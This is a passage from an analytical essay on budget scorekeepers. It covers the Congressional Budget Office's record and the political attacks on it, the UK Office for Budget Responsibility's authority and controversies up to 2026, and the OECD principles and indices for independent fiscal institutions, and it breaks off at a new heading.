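CBO's 2001 projection of $5.6 trillion in surpluses over ten years helped the party in power by making it easier for George W. Bush to pass a large tax cut. The surpluses never appeared. The White House had projected about the same amount, and Joyce discusses the case as a failed forecast, without suggesting bias. A sceptical Democrat could still count it as a favourable finding for Republicans from a director they had appointed.

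President Obama promised not to sign a health bill that added to the deficit, and a former Senate aide told Joyce that this had "handed CBO the keys". CBO had prepared for the debate by publishing a guide in December 2008 to how it would treat the main elements of a reform, along with a volume of options and their costs. Committees wrote their bills with the scoring in mind and revised them when an estimate came back too high. In the end, CBO estimated that the law would reduce deficits in the first ten years and afterwards.

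Critics saw the match between the president's target and CBO's score as a sign of collusion. Joyce replied that the drafters had kept changing the bill until it met the target. If so, the final score would have been favourable whether CBO was neutral or partisan, so it is weak evidence of either. The earlier estimates, which Democrats disputed at the time, are better evidence.

When Republicans tried to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017, CBO's director was Keith Hall, whom they had appointed in 2015. CBO estimates costs and seldom measures benefits, but that March it also estimated that the first House bill would leave 24 million more people uninsured by 2026. Repeal failed in the Senate. The National Taxpayers Union's *Building on CBO's Transparency Progress* (2021) sets out the critics' argument that the number of people choosing to go without insurance later rose by only a fraction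 of what CBO had projected, and that ordinary members could not find out how CBO reached its figures. The budget committees responded with a series of hearings on CBO's work, among the first since the agency's creation.

The next director, Phillip Swagel, had been a Treasury official under George W. Bush. In 2019 the Democratic chair of the House Budget Committee and the Republican chair of the Senate Budget Committee both recommended him. By 2021 some Democrats were discussing whether to fire him because his scores were getting in the way of President Biden's plans, according to LegBranch, citing a report in *Mother Jones*. They did not fire him. Later that year some legislators refused to vote on one of those plans, the Build Back Better bill, until CBO had scored it (Sarin 2026, *Broken Budgeting*).

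In 2025 CBO estimated that the House version of the Republicans' tax and spending bill, which contained most of the party's programme, would add about $2.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. Republicans still passed the bill, in a version with a higher projected cost.

The theory of findings against interest used invented rates, with a neutral scorekeeper issuing such findings half the time and a partisan one a tenth of the time. Those rates give a rough estimate of how strongly this record supports CBO's neutrality. Excluding the mixed case of 1981, CBO has four findings against interest and two favourable ones. Someone who began with even odds would end at about 193 to 1 in favour of neutrality. But if a cautious partisan would issue findings against interest 40 per cent of the time, the same record gives odds of only 1.7 to 1, or a 63 per cent chance that CBO is neutral.

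These cases are also a biased sample, because people remember them partly for being surprising. Suppose CBO has scored 50 major bills since 1975. A partisan office would have issued about five findings against interest, enough to fill most of the table, and a neutral one about 25. To tell the two apart, we would need to count such findings across all 50 bills, but Joyce's history concentrates on well-known disputes. In CBO's favour, the seven episodes concern leading projects of six presidents, where a partisan office would have had the most reason to cheat.

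### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

The $2.4 trillion estimate angered Republican leaders. House Speaker Mike Johnson said, "We're not buying the CBO's estimates." Senator Rand Paul called CBO's staff "government bean counters" who had never heard of economic growth, and President Trump called the office "Democrat controlled", the public radio station WFDD reported.

Paul's complaint has some basis, because conventional scores leave out any growth that a tax cut brings. But that convention is long-standing, and most tax estimates come from the Joint Committee on Taxation rather than CBO. Critics added that revenue after the 2017 tax cuts had exceeded CBO's projection by roughly $1.5 trillion. Defenders attributed the gap to the pandemic and the inflation that followed. Jessica Riedl of the Manhattan Institute, a right-leaning think tank, told WFDD that CBO was more accurate than its critics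 suggested.

Other critics pointed to CBO staff who had given money to Democratic candidates or left-leaning organisations over the past 25 years. In an article excerpted on the economics blog Econbrowser, Joyce replied that the *Washington Post*'s fact-checker had debunked the significance of the donations. He also cited the law on hiring and the nonpartisan culture that Rivlin established. CBO also restricts its employees' political activities.

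The donations are evidence that some analysts have political preferences, and managers may not obey the hiring law. But preferences matter only if they change the estimates. Even if CBO's staff also leaned towards the Democrats in 1977 and 1994, they still produced estimates that damaged Carter's and Clinton's plans.

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who directed CBO from 2003 to 2005 and now runs a centre-right group, said its reports were "as fair as they can make it". He thought the only new thing about the dispute was how openly the White House had joined in, since presidents had often left such fights to their allies in Congress. Joyce thought the change was that more of the criticism was coming from inside Congress, and that the budget committees, which had generally defended CBO in the past, were giving it little support.

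On 15 January 2026 Cory Mills, a Florida Republican, introduced House Resolution 1006, *Removing the Director of the Congressional Budget Office* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The one-sentence resolution contains no reasons, but Mills gave some in a press release, *Congressman Cory Mills Introduces the "China Budget Act"* (Office of Congressman Cory Mills, 2026). He argued that CBO had obstructed Trump's tax cuts while underestimating the cost of Obamacare and green spending by billions. He also said that CBO did not explain the basis of its decisions and that Congress had "no ability to contest or audit" them. A companion bill would rename CBO the "China Budget Office" because, in his view, its estimates held back military spending and so helped an adversary.

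CBO's estimates are only advisory, and they did not stop Congress from passing the 2017 and 2025 tax cuts. Mills has a stronger case about auditing, although CBO must describe the basis of each estimate. He also wrote that an elected person should hold the director's power, but elected officials can already dismiss the director at any time. His resolution, which went to the House Budget Committee, proposed that they do so.

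### Rival explanations

Joyce attributes CBO's standing to its leaders, a staff content to work out of sight, and the budget committees that protected it. He says the committees acted partly from self-interest, because a credible CBO gave them more power and strengthened Congress against the president. He counts four of the ten directors as nominal Democrats and six as nominal Republicans, and says all ten kept to Rivlin's idea of a neutral office.

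The political scientist Bruce Bimber put more weight on incentives in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996). Analysts in the executive branch serve one president and may prosper by telling him what he wants to hear. An agency of Congress answers to members of two parties, two chambers and dozens of committees. The members it offends this year may control its budget after the next election, so it survives by staying neutral.

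Joyce's explanation implies that a partisan director could ruin CBO within a few years, whereas Bimber's implies that fear of the next majority would restrain such a director. By Joyce's account, CBO has never had a partisan director, so its history cannot show which explanation is right.

Bimber's main case was the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972 to study the effects of new technology. OTA had a stronger formal guarantee of balance than CBO does. Six senators and six representatives governed it, with equal numbers from each party, and in 1995 it had 190 employees and a budget of about $22 million, according to AIP's *On the Edge* (1995). It produced some 750 studies and other papers. Congress nevertheless stopped funding it in 1995.

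The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) collects the arguments from both sides. Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the House bill that ended OTA's funding, admitted that OTA had "done a good job" with "good, solid professionals", but said other agencies could do the same work. Many of OTA's reports also came too late to be useful, since a full study could take 18 months or more. Some conservatives thought OTA was biased. They objected most to its criticism of President Reagan's missile defense plan, which Senator Jesse Helms said OTA was "obsessed" with discrediting.

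Blair's *Closing OTA* (2013) attributes the closure more to politics and procedure than to the quality of the work. OTA had support in both parties, but no established congressional procedure depended on it and few ordinary members used it. The Republicans who took control of Congress in 1995 had promised large spending cuts. They could claim to have abolished an entire agency by closing OTA, while cutting less than 1 per cent of the legislative branch's budget.

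The same Republicans treated CBO very differently. In 1995 they insisted that President Clinton use CBO's economic assumptions, as he had once pledged to do. CBO's forecasts were gloomier than the White House's, so using them required deeper spending cuts, which many Republicans wanted. The disagreement helped cause what was then the longest government shutdown on record. The Republican majority needed CBO's figures but could do without the small neutral agency it closed within about a year of this dispute.

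*Keeping Score* (Rocco 2021) argues that a reputation for neutral competence cannot explain CBO's survival, because Congress has cut back other institutions with similar reputations. Rocco attributes CBO's survival to political support and to Congress's growing investment in budget expertise. In Joyce's summary of the argument, persistent deficits kept CBO's figures relevant, and the budget committees gained power by building up the office. Members who disliked the scores, such as the Republicans who campaigned for dynamic scoring, found it more useful to press for different methods than to abolish CBO. Congress was still investing in September 2024, when it passed a law that widened CBO's access to other agencies' data.

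OTA and CBO differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate one cause. The law requires a CBO estimate for almost every bill that a committee approves, about 530 a year between 1995 and 2009, while Congress could pass any law without hearing from OTA. OTA's opponents could name several bodies to replace it, but no think tank supplies budget figures for every bill on consistent assumptions. The Carter estimate had also given Republicans a reason to be less suspicious of CBO, whereas OTA's best-known dispute gave them no such reason because it hurt a Republican president when Democrats mostly controlled Congress. Someone who thinks reputation was decisive can therefore explain OTA's closure too.

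Joyce's interviews provide some direct evidence for another mechanism, the fear of exposure. Former career staff at the White House budget office told him that they used the prospect of a competing CBO estimate to talk political appointees out of exaggerated claims. Lupia and McCubbins's model predicts this effect when a speaker expects someone to verify his statement. Fear of exposure may have made the White House's figures less exaggerated, but CBO has no comparable rival checking most of its own.

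A single agency's history can rule out some explanations, such as strong legal protection, and can show that events happened in the order an explanation requires. For example, Republicans warmed to CBO after the Carter estimate, but the history cannot show that they would have stayed hostile without that estimate. CBO's survival also does not prove that members trust it. They may keep it because they need a number to enforce their rules, whether or not they believe the number.

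The period since 2025 may help show which causes kept CBO's analysts honest. If the budget committees no longer defend CBO and its estimates remain as unwelcome to the majority as before, the committees' protection was probably not one of them. Swagel's term as director ends on 3 January 2027, though he can stay until Congress appoints a successor. Members of both parties have wanted to fire him, and Democratic leaders will decide whether to keep him after their party takes control of Congress that month.

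## How the Office for Budget Responsibility gained authority and lost some of it

Until 2010, Treasury officials prepared Britain's official forecast, and the chancellor of the exchequer (the finance minister) could overrule them. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) then took over the forecast.

### Why a chancellor gave up his forecast

Chancellors had never much liked publishing forecasts. In *Has the OBR experiment been worthwhile?* (2024), Robert Chote, the OBR's first full-time chair, writes that a Labour government began publishing them in 1947, and its successors stopped, restarted and stopped again before the practice settled in 1968. He points out that forecasts are almost always wrong, which embarrasses politicians. In 1969 Sir Alec Cairncross, the head of the government's economic service, gave another reason for their reluctance. Once ministers publish a forecast, people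 treat it as a plan and blame them for being content with it.

By 2010 the Treasury's figures had a poor reputation, after Gordon Brown, as chancellor, had presented a run of over-optimistic deficit forecasts. Chote told a Treasury Committee hearing in February 2026, published as *The OBR* (2026), that he thought the problem lay more in less visible judgements, such as how much tax banks would pay, than in the growth forecast, which anyone could compare with other forecasts. Outsiders could see that the errors kept going in the same direction, but they could not rework the judgements beforehand.

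George Osborne, who became chancellor in May 2010 and wanted large spending cuts, had something to gain from a forecaster with no stake in the results, because controlling the figures would help him little if nobody believed them. Before applying to lead the OBR, Chote consulted two former Treasury officials. One encouraged him, and the other warned that it was probably "a cynical ruse" to let Osborne dodge responsibility for a misguided strategy.

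### What the 2011 Act provides

The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 requires the OBR to examine and report on whether the public finances are sustainable. A committee of three, including the chair, runs the OBR and takes responsibility for its judgements. The Act also entitles the OBR to see all government information it reasonably needs and to demand an explanation from whoever holds it. The Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) sets out these powers. The Treasury writes the separate charter that contains the fiscal rules.

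The chancellor also chooses the three members, but cannot appoint or dismiss any of them without the consent of the Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that questions each nominee. Osborne said he wanted "absolutely no doubt that this is an independent body". On paper, the members are better protected than the director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO).

This protection is limited because a determined majority on the committee could approve a weak candidate or a dismissal, and in September 2026 seven of its eleven members belonged to the governing Labour Party. The committee has approved every chair so far, and the veto probably works mostly by discouraging chancellors from nominating people who would embarrass them.

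The OBR's funding is less secure. The Treasury sets its budget, and Richard Hughes, who succeeded Chote in 2020, told the Treasury Committee that MPs could publicise a cut but could not reverse it. Neither he nor Chote had needed to ask for help. Chote thought this was because the Treasury relies on the OBR's forecast, so leaving the OBR short of staff would make the Treasury's work harder.

### A forecast round, step by step

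The Office for Budget Responsibility gave the main dates for its latest round in the foreword to its October 2026 forecast.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 July | The OBR gives the incoming chancellor its view of the economy and public finances |
| 31 July | The chancellor announces the Budget date, with more than the required ten weeks' notice |
| 19 August | Last of the ten working days of market prices behind the first economic forecast |
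| 8 September | The OBR completes that economic forecast, which leaves out new policies |
| 22 October | Work on the full forecast ends |
| 28 October | The chancellor presents the Budget and the OBR publishes |

Over the summer the OBR sends its assumptions about wages, prices and interest rates to the tax authority and other departments, which use them to forecast each tax and type of spending. OBR staff then question the officials about recent data and any change of method. The result is the "pre-measures" forecast, the British version of a baseline. The OBR sends it privately to the chancellor, who can see how much room the fiscal rules leave before deciding on taxes and spending.

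The OBR next examines the costings of the new measures. Suppose the pre-measures forecast shows a chancellor missing her main fiscal rule by £5 billion, and she wants to meet it with £15 billion to spare. She needs measures that raise £20 billion on figures the OBR will certify. If the tax authority's draft costing estimates that a crackdown on avoidance will raise £3 billion, but the OBR will certify only £2 billion, she must find another £1 billion. The OBR's challenge to one costing has then changed the Budget, although the OBR has not told her to raise any tax.

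The Treasury also tries to persuade the OBR that its policies will help the economy, presenting papers at what officials call the indirect effects meeting. Chote told the Treasury Committee that in ten years the Treasury had never used a paper to report that an earlier policy had worked less well than expected. When the OBR became more open in 2022 about how it judged such effects, departments overwhelmed it with proposals, most of them far too small to matter. The OBR eventually counted 19 policies with some effect on the economy's capacity. In November 2025 it decided to include only effects that change potential output by at least 0.1 per cent by the forecast's final year, a test only six of the 19 would have met.

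A certified costing can still be imprecise. The OBR grades each costing's uncertainty by the quality of the data, the difficulty of the modelling and how much people might change their behaviour. Its October 2026 forecast has a separate section on the measures with highly uncertain costings. The certified figure counts in full towards the fiscal rules, however uncertain it is.

### Figures the OBR takes on trust

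Under Chote, the OBR relied on the equivalent of 125 full-time officials in other departments, and he considers their expertise a strength. But the OBR's legal right to information is of little use when its staff do not know what to ask for.

In its March 2024 forecast, the OBR largely accepted the Treasury's assurance that departments would keep to their fixed spending limits. That July a new Labour chancellor, Rachel Reeves, accused her Conservative predecessors of concealing an overspend of about £22 billion. The OBR reviewed its forecast and reported in October 2024 that the Treasury had known of some £9.5 billion of pressure on that year's budgets and had not disclosed it. The OBR wrote that it would have reached a materially different judgement with that information. The review supported Reeves's complaint that the Treasury had withheld information, but the undisclosed pressure it found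 was less than half of the overspend she had alleged.

The OBR has since gained an explicit right to disbelieve departments' spending plans and use its own estimate. Hughes expects this to improve the later years of the forecast. Chote is wary because guessing what future ministers will spend could draw the OBR into politics. The OBR must still accept other stated policies at face value. Governments always say that fuel duty will rise with inflation and then cancel the rise, yet the OBR has to include the promised revenue in its central forecast. It can only publish an alternative showing what happens if the rise never comes.

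### September 2022: a Budget without a forecast

On 23 September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, chancellor under the new prime minister, Liz Truss, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year by 2026-27. The OBR had offered him a forecast to go with them, but he had not asked for one. The following Monday the pound fell to a record low against the dollar. Within three trading days the interest rate on 30-year government bonds had risen by more than a percentage point. On 28 September the Bank of England began buying bonds. Kwarteng lost his job in October, his successor cancelled most of the tax cuts, and Truss resigned.

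Many people in British politics concluded that markets had punished a government for ignoring the OBR. Hughes told the Treasury Committee that the uncertainty that followed would have been smaller and shorter with a forecast. The episode can't show how much the missing forecast mattered, because several other things went wrong that week and there is no case of the same tax cuts with a forecast to compare it with.

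The tax cuts were large and permanent, and Kwarteng said two days later that there was more to come. He had already dismissed the Treasury's most senior official. Interest rates were rising around the world, and the day before his statement the Bank of England had confirmed plans to sell government bonds. Pension funds had also borrowed to increase their exposure to these bonds. As prices fell, the funds needed cash quickly and sold bonds, which pushed prices down further.

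The order of events gives a little evidence about why rates rose. Investors had known for days that there would be no forecast, so the news on 23 September was the tax cuts, which went further than expected. On the day the Bank stepped in, the 30-year rate fell by about a percentage point, although the tax plans were unchanged and there was still no forecast. This suggests forced selling had caused much of the rise, though the Bank's purchases would have lowered the rate in any case.

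On 8 September Truss had announced a cap on energy bills that outside analysts thought could cost more than £100 billion. It came with no OBR forecast and no official costing, yet no comparable panic followed. The comparison is only partial, because the cap was temporary and investors expected something like it. But a large promise without a forecast was evidently not enough to cause a crisis.

A forecast would not necessarily have calmed investors either, since it would probably have shown debt rising and the fiscal rules broken. But it might have made Kwarteng shrink the package before he announced it. Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026) argue in *The OBR* that independent fiscal institutions lower government borrowing costs, which makes it plausible that the missing forecast had some effect. It most likely made a bad reaction somewhat worse by leaving investors to guess at the damage and suggesting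 that ministers did not want to know. The evidence does not show how much of the reaction it caused, and does not support the common view that it was the main cause.

The political effect was clearer. John Glen, a Conservative MP and former Treasury minister, has argued that since 2022 no chancellor could in practice defy the OBR. Thomas (2026) wrote in *The next Prime Minister can change the conversation on the fiscal rules* that the OBR had become "an obsession in British politics" since Truss's fall. So much of the OBR's recent authority rests on a lesson that politicians drew from the events of one week, which had many causes.

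Labour responded with the Budget Responsibility Act 2024, which requires the Treasury to ask the OBR for an assessment before announcing measures worth at least 1 per cent of national income in any year, roughly £30 billion. If the Treasury doesn't ask, the OBR must tell the Treasury Committee and produce an assessment as soon as it can. Kwarteng's tax cuts would have triggered this "fiscal lock". Temporary emergency measures are exempt, so the energy cap probably would have been too. Chote supports the principle but doubts that the OBR can start a forecast whenever it likes, because the work takes about eight weeks and depends on departments that have other duties.

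### The productivity dispute

In the summer of 2025 the OBR reviewed how fast the economy could grow and cut its forecast for underlying productivity growth from 1.3 to 1.0 per cent a year. MPs put the cost to Reeves at £16 billion. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Growth that is 0.3 points lower for four years leaves the economy about 1.2 per cent smaller, and 1.2 per cent of £1.5 trillion in revenue is £18 billion. Higher forecasts for wages and prices, which raise tax receipts, offset much of the loss.

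Chris Coghlan, a Liberal Democrat on the Treasury Committee, called this kind of forecast "fairly finger-in-the-air". Chote thought that unfair, but admitted there is "a limited amount of science" in it. The main judgement is how much weight to give the weak years since 2008 relative to the stronger decades before.

Labour politicians objected most to the timing. Gemma Tetlow of the Institute for Government, a think tank, explains why in *A strong OBR is in everyone's interests*. The OBR cut its productivity forecast in 2017 and did not change it again until 2025, although most other forecasters were more pessimistic. The OBR's optimistic forecast made it easier for Jeremy Hunt, Reeves's Conservative predecessor, to cut payroll taxes shortly before the 2024 election. The OBR said it needed time after the pandemic and the energy crisis to see the underlying trend.

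Taken with the rest of the OBR's record, this looks more like slowness than bias towards the Conservatives, though someone who suspected such bias could count it as evidence. Reeves benefited from the same optimism in her first two forecasts, and Chote recalls cutting the productivity forecast about four times, always under Conservative chancellors. Those cuts are only weak evidence against bias, because after years of poor data even a partisan forecaster would have had to make them. The change in 2025 also brought the OBR closer to the Bank of England.

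Before the Budget, newspapers published many stories about what the OBR was telling the Treasury. Some suggested that the forecast had improved at the last minute, and others that the OBR had helped Reeves by choosing a convenient period for measuring interest rates. Hughes wrote to the Treasury Committee to deny both and to set out how the forecast had changed. The OBR described the letter as an unusual step that it does not intend to repeat, because it wants its exchanges with the Treasury to stay private until the forecast is final. That privacy helps the OBR get information from departments, but it also means the public cannot check a misleading leak until Budget day.

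### The early release and a new chair

On 26 November 2025, people looking for the OBR's forecast early were able to open it on the OBR's website before Reeves had begun her Budget speech, because the OBR had configured the site wrongly. The OBR's non-executive board members led an investigation, which reported on 1 December. A minister told MPs that they had judged the early release the "worst failure in the 15-year history of the OBR" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Hughes resigned while the minister was still speaking.

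The investigators did not have time to examine earlier releases in depth and wanted experts to do so urgently. The National Cyber Security Centre completed that work in February 2026. The failure occurred partly because the OBR ran its website outside the government's network, apparently to keep its distance from the Treasury, as a Liberal Democrat MP noted in the debate reported in Westminster Brief's *OBR*. The OBR now publishes its forecasts on the government's website, and the Treasury posted the March 2026 forecast on its behalf.

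The mistake was serious because traders could act on the forecast before Parliament had heard it, but it had no bearing on whether the figures were honest or well made. It also gave Reeves the chance to replace a chair with whom Tetlow said she had "a fractious relationship". Tetlow warned that choosing someone more compliant would damage confidence in the public finances.

The post stayed empty for more than seven months while the two remaining members ran the OBR. In June 2026 Reeves nominated Jonathan Haskel, an economics professor at Imperial College London who had served on the Bank of England's interest-rate committee. According to the OBR, the MPs reported in July that they were satisfied with his "professional competence and personal independence". They also complained about how long the Treasury had taken and warned that a future committee could ignore any request to hurry.

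Haskel's first forecast, on 28 October 2026, accompanied the first Budget of a new chancellor, John Healey, under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham. Investment Week's *Budget 26* (2026) reported that conflict in the Middle East had cut the margin against the main fiscal rule by more than £8 billion, to £15 billion. Haskel, whom a Labour chancellor had chosen, thus gave a Labour government an unwelcome forecast. This is only modest evidence of his independence, because energy prices had visibly risen and a forecast that ignored them would have looked absurd.

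### What the parties want from it

The government supports the OBR as it is. In December 2025 a Treasury minister told the House of Lords that the government remained "absolutely committed" to the OBR's independence, according to Parallel Parliament's *OBR* (2025). Another, Torsten Bell, told the Treasury Committee in June 2026 that the OBR exists to take optimism out of the forecasts, that ministers are free to reject its figures, and that it should keep out of policy (*The OBR*, 2026). Burnham and Healey came to power shortly afterwards and have kept the arrangement, basing a Budget on the OBR's forecast.

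Some of the sharpest criticism has come from within Labour. Louise Haigh, a former cabinet minister, called the OBR an "unelected institution dictating the limits of government ambition". Glen, a Conservative, says he deeply respects the OBR but it no longer works as its designers intended. The Liberal Democrats thanked Hughes for his service and asked how the government would prevent another early release.

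Opponents of the government also cite the OBR. Two days after the October Budget, Robert Jenrick of Reform UK cited it as proof that no measure would raise growth, in an article headed *The OBR is clear* (Jenrick, 2026). The 0.1 per cent threshold makes such claims easier to make, because a measure that would raise output by 0.05 per cent does not change the forecast.

The law bars the OBR from examining opposition policies, so Reform UK's *Our Pledges To You* includes the party's own costings. It promises to raise the amount people can earn tax-free from £12,570 to £15,000. Glen suggested changing the law. Bell replied that a party might spend an election campaign calling the OBR "a bunch of liars" and then have to govern with its forecasts.

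Two parliamentary inquiries supported the OBR in 2026. Stewart Wood, the Labour peer who chairs the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee, called criticisms of the OBR "misguided", according to City AM's *Labour peer tells Reeves not to use headroom as ‘piggy bank’*. In September the Treasury Committee told policymakers to stop blaming the OBR for difficult decisions, according to Investment Week's *MPs warn policymakers to stop using OBR as scapegoat* (2026).

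### Does the OBR have too much power?

Critics accept that the OBR has no legal veto but argue that it has acquired a practical one, because since 2022 chancellors have feared how investors would react if a chancellor disputed its verdict on the fiscal rules. Ben Clift, a political economist who has written a book about the OBR, told the Treasury Committee in March that some plans never leave the Treasury because officials expect the OBR to judge them badly (*The OBR*, 2026). Voters never hear of those plans, so they cannot hold anyone responsible for dropping them.

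The judgements behind this power are also open to dispute. Lydia Prieg of the New Economics Foundation, a left-leaning think tank, argued that even choosing a value from the middle of the research literature is a value judgement, because it favours existing ways of doing things. In 2024, for example, the OBR assumed that each extra £1 of public investment would bring in 30p of private investment, and the government's official forecast used that figure. The OBR also tested cases in which private investment rose by £2 or fell by 50p. Clift added that one member of the three-person committee often makes the main economic judgements.

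Prieg would give the forecast back to the Treasury and have a larger committee, perhaps of nine, criticise it in public. A chancellor could go ahead with an assumption if a third of the members thought it reasonable, and voters would know that experts were divided. Julian Jessop of the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs would also return the forecast to the Treasury, with an independent body to point out clear errors. He thinks the OBR is too cautious about the benefits of economic reforms. Critics on the left and right want much the same change, though they hope it will make room for different policies.

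Ruth Curtice, who runs the Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, replied that critics of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) had misdiagnosed the problem. On average the OBR has been too optimistic about the economy, so it has given chancellors more room than they should have had. She also rejected the word "veto", since a chancellor who disagrees with the OBR can go ahead anyway. Hughes pointed out that British fiscal rules had lasted 1.8 years on average over the past decade. Ministers can evidently replace rules they find too tight. Chote warned that bodies which only review a government's forecast often have to fight for information that the OBR gets routinely.

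Curtice's point about optimism is a strong reason not to give the forecast back to the Treasury, whose forecasts were also too optimistic before 2010. It does not fully answer Jessop, because a forecaster can be too optimistic about the economy as a whole and too cautious about a particular reform. Clift thinks the OBR may be doing both, and would correct the general optimism before giving more credit to individual policies.

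The OBR's power also depends on the margin chancellors leave themselves. Glen put the average from 2010 to 2024 at about £25 billion. A chancellor with that margin could have absorbed a £16 billion downgrade without changing her plans, and still had £9 billion to spare. Healey's margin is £15 billion, so the same downgrade would leave him £1 billion short. A Treasury forecast would leave him just as short unless it was more optimistic. Curtice would keep the OBR's role and enlarge its committee from three members to five, which would make the forecast depend less on one economist's view of productivity.

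## The OECD principles and comparisons across countries

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has lasted half a century with little legal protection. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has more legal protection, but critics on the left and right want to take away its forecasting role. Two bodies are too few to show which safeguards matter. Most rich democracies now have a similar body, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, has set out what it thinks such bodies need.

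### Twenty-two principles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles for Independent Fiscal Institutions* (2014) contains 22 principles under nine headings. The OECD uses "independent fiscal institution" to mean both fiscal councils and parliamentary budget offices. The text came out of more than two years of talks that included the heads of existing institutions. The last column of the table gives the main threat to trust that each heading addresses.

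| Heading (number of principles) | Content | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Local ownership (2) | Support across the political spectrum; a design that suits the country | Capture or abolition by the next government |
| Independence and non-partisanship (6) | No role in making policy; a head chosen on merit; fixed terms and stated grounds for dismissal; a paid, preferably full-time head with no conflicts of interest; freedom to hire and dismiss staff; open competition for jobs | Capture |
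| Mandate (3) | Tasks defined in law; freedom to start its own studies; clear links to the budget process | Capture, by steering it away from awkward subjects |
| Resources (1) | Enough money for its tasks, preferably promised for several years | Starvation of funds |
| Relationship with the legislature (2) | Reports and hearings in time for debates; legal rules on who may request analysis | Capture by the executive |
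| Access to information (2) | A legal right to full and timely information; any limits defined in law | Denial of information |
| Transparency (4) | Openness about its work; free publication of reports, data and methods; release dates fixed in advance; reports in its own name | Secrecy |
| Communications (1) | Channels to the media and the public from the start | Secrecy in practice, when nobody hears of a report |
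| External evaluation (1) | A mechanism for review by outside experts | Lack of outside review |

The OECD principles call for fixed release dates, which stop a scorekeeper from helping one party by holding back a report until after a vote. They also cover communications, because scorekeepers can only persuade and so depend on public pressure to make governments listen. The OECD prefers requests for analysis to come from committees rather than from individual members or parties. This limits the workload, but the majority usually controls the committees, and an opposition member may have no other way to get an estimate.

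The OECD's transparency principles come closest to allowing an audit, because they call for a full account of data and methods. With that account, a legislator could follow the reasoning behind a score, but she could not redo the calculation without confidential tax records, and the OECD accepts limits on access to those.

CBO was among the older bodies whose experience inspired the OECD principles. It falls short of them on dismissal and funding, so a body can evidently earn trust without every safeguard they recommend.

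The OECD does not recommend that every country create such a body. It leaves the choice to each country and recognises that other arrangements may work equally well in some.

### How closely countries follow them

In January 2022 the OECD reported that its members had applied the principles widely, with the most progress on access to information and external evaluation. It lacked good evidence on whether the bodies communicated effectively and on how much money a given set of tasks required.

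European figures suggest that many countries can apply the OECD principles without applying them fully. The European Commission's *The capacity and tasks of independent fiscal institutions in the EU* (2025) covers 31 bodies. Their median staff was 6.5 people, about four of them economists or legal experts, and their median budget was around €900,000. Only about half were legally forbidden to take instructions from anyone. Two thirds had never been externally evaluated, and a quarter were not invited to appear in parliament in 2024. Very few countries protect the bodies' funding by law, though Malta ties its council's funding to inflation. About three quarters of the bodies have a legal right to information, but the Commission found that governments with such laws still sometimes supply data late or incomplete.

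The councils themselves have asked for more. In February 2022 their association published the EU Network of Independent Fiscal Institutions' *Minimum Standards and Strengthening the Mandates of national IFIs* (2022), which called for minimum standards across the European Union. The network wanted every council to have:

- a mandate to address government and parliament and to publish its findings
- enough resources, and flexibility in managing them
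- good and timely access to information
- a working "comply or explain" rule
- safeguards against political pressure.

Under "comply or explain", a government must follow the council's assessment or explain why it has not. This helps a legislator who cannot check the figures by letting her compare two sets of arguments, the first of Goldman's tests for a novice. An EU directive amended in 2024 requires this rule and external evaluations of councils, and it bans councils from taking instructions. Member states had until the end of 2025 to write these requirements into national law. The Commission is still exploring what the minimum standards for a council's capacity should be.

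Northern Ireland's fiscal council shows how a law can satisfy many of the OECD principles and still leave a serious gap. In 2025 the OECD reviewed a Bill to put the council on a legal footing. *Northern Ireland Fiscal Council Bill* judged the text well aligned with ten principles, partially aligned with four and poorly aligned with seven. The remaining principle, broad national ownership, cannot be judged from the wording of a Bill. The council would have clear tasks, a legal right to information and regular external reviews. However, the Department of Finance would appoint its members without having to look for any particular qualifications, approve the terms on which it hires staff, and fund it from the department's own estimates. A finance ministry could use those three powers to weaken a council without changing any of its other rights.

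### Measuring independence

*Independent fiscal institutions* (Caldera Sánchez, Garda and colleagues, 2024) groups 41 bodies by their tasks and staff numbers. It uses k-means clustering, which divides items into a chosen number of groups so that each item is as close as possible to its group's average. Two statistical tests suggested four groups.

| Group | Bodies | Typical staff | Main work | Examples |
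|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fiscal councils | 19 | Under 10 | Check whether the government keeps its fiscal rules | Sweden, Hungary, Germany |
| Parliamentary budget offices | 9 | Over 50 | Cost policies and answer legislators' requests | United States, Canada, South Korea |
| Medium-sized councils | 9 | 10 to 20 | Check fiscal rules and cost some policies | Spain, Italy, Slovakia |
| Official forecasters | 4 | Over 50 | Produce the official economic forecast and cost policies | United Kingdom, Netherlands |

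Only bodies in the second and fourth groups have an official role in costing policies, so most fiscal councils are not scorekeepers in the full sense. A good record for councils in general may therefore be weak evidence that scores are reliable.

The same paper updates an OECD index of independence, which gives equal weight to four parts: leadership, law and finance, operations, and information and transparency. Each part is the average of several questions. The official forecasters had the highest average in all four parts, and their lead was largest in finance. Only 14 per cent of all the bodies had multi-year funding guaranteed by law, 54 per cent had a separate line in the budget, and 41 per cent had full control over recruitment within their budgets.

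A high average can hide a fatal weakness. Suppose a council has perfect scores for leadership, operations and information. The law establishes it securely, but it has no separate budget line, multi-year funding or control over hiring, so it gets one point out of four, or 0.25, for law and finance. Its overall score is 3.25 divided by 4, or 0.81, yet a government could close it in practice by refusing to pay the staff. The lowest of the four scores would be a better warning than the average.

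The index also relies heavily on formal rules, and practice can be better or worse than the rules suggest. Spain's council has a strong founding law, but public bodies repeatedly refused its requests for information or answered late, and in 2016 it took the central government to court. The government then removed some of the obstacles. In South Korea, the law lets the Speaker of the National Assembly dismiss the head of the budget office, who has no fixed term. The assembly has reduced the danger by setting up a committee that involves both the ruling party and the opposition in the appointment.

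### What the statistical studies found

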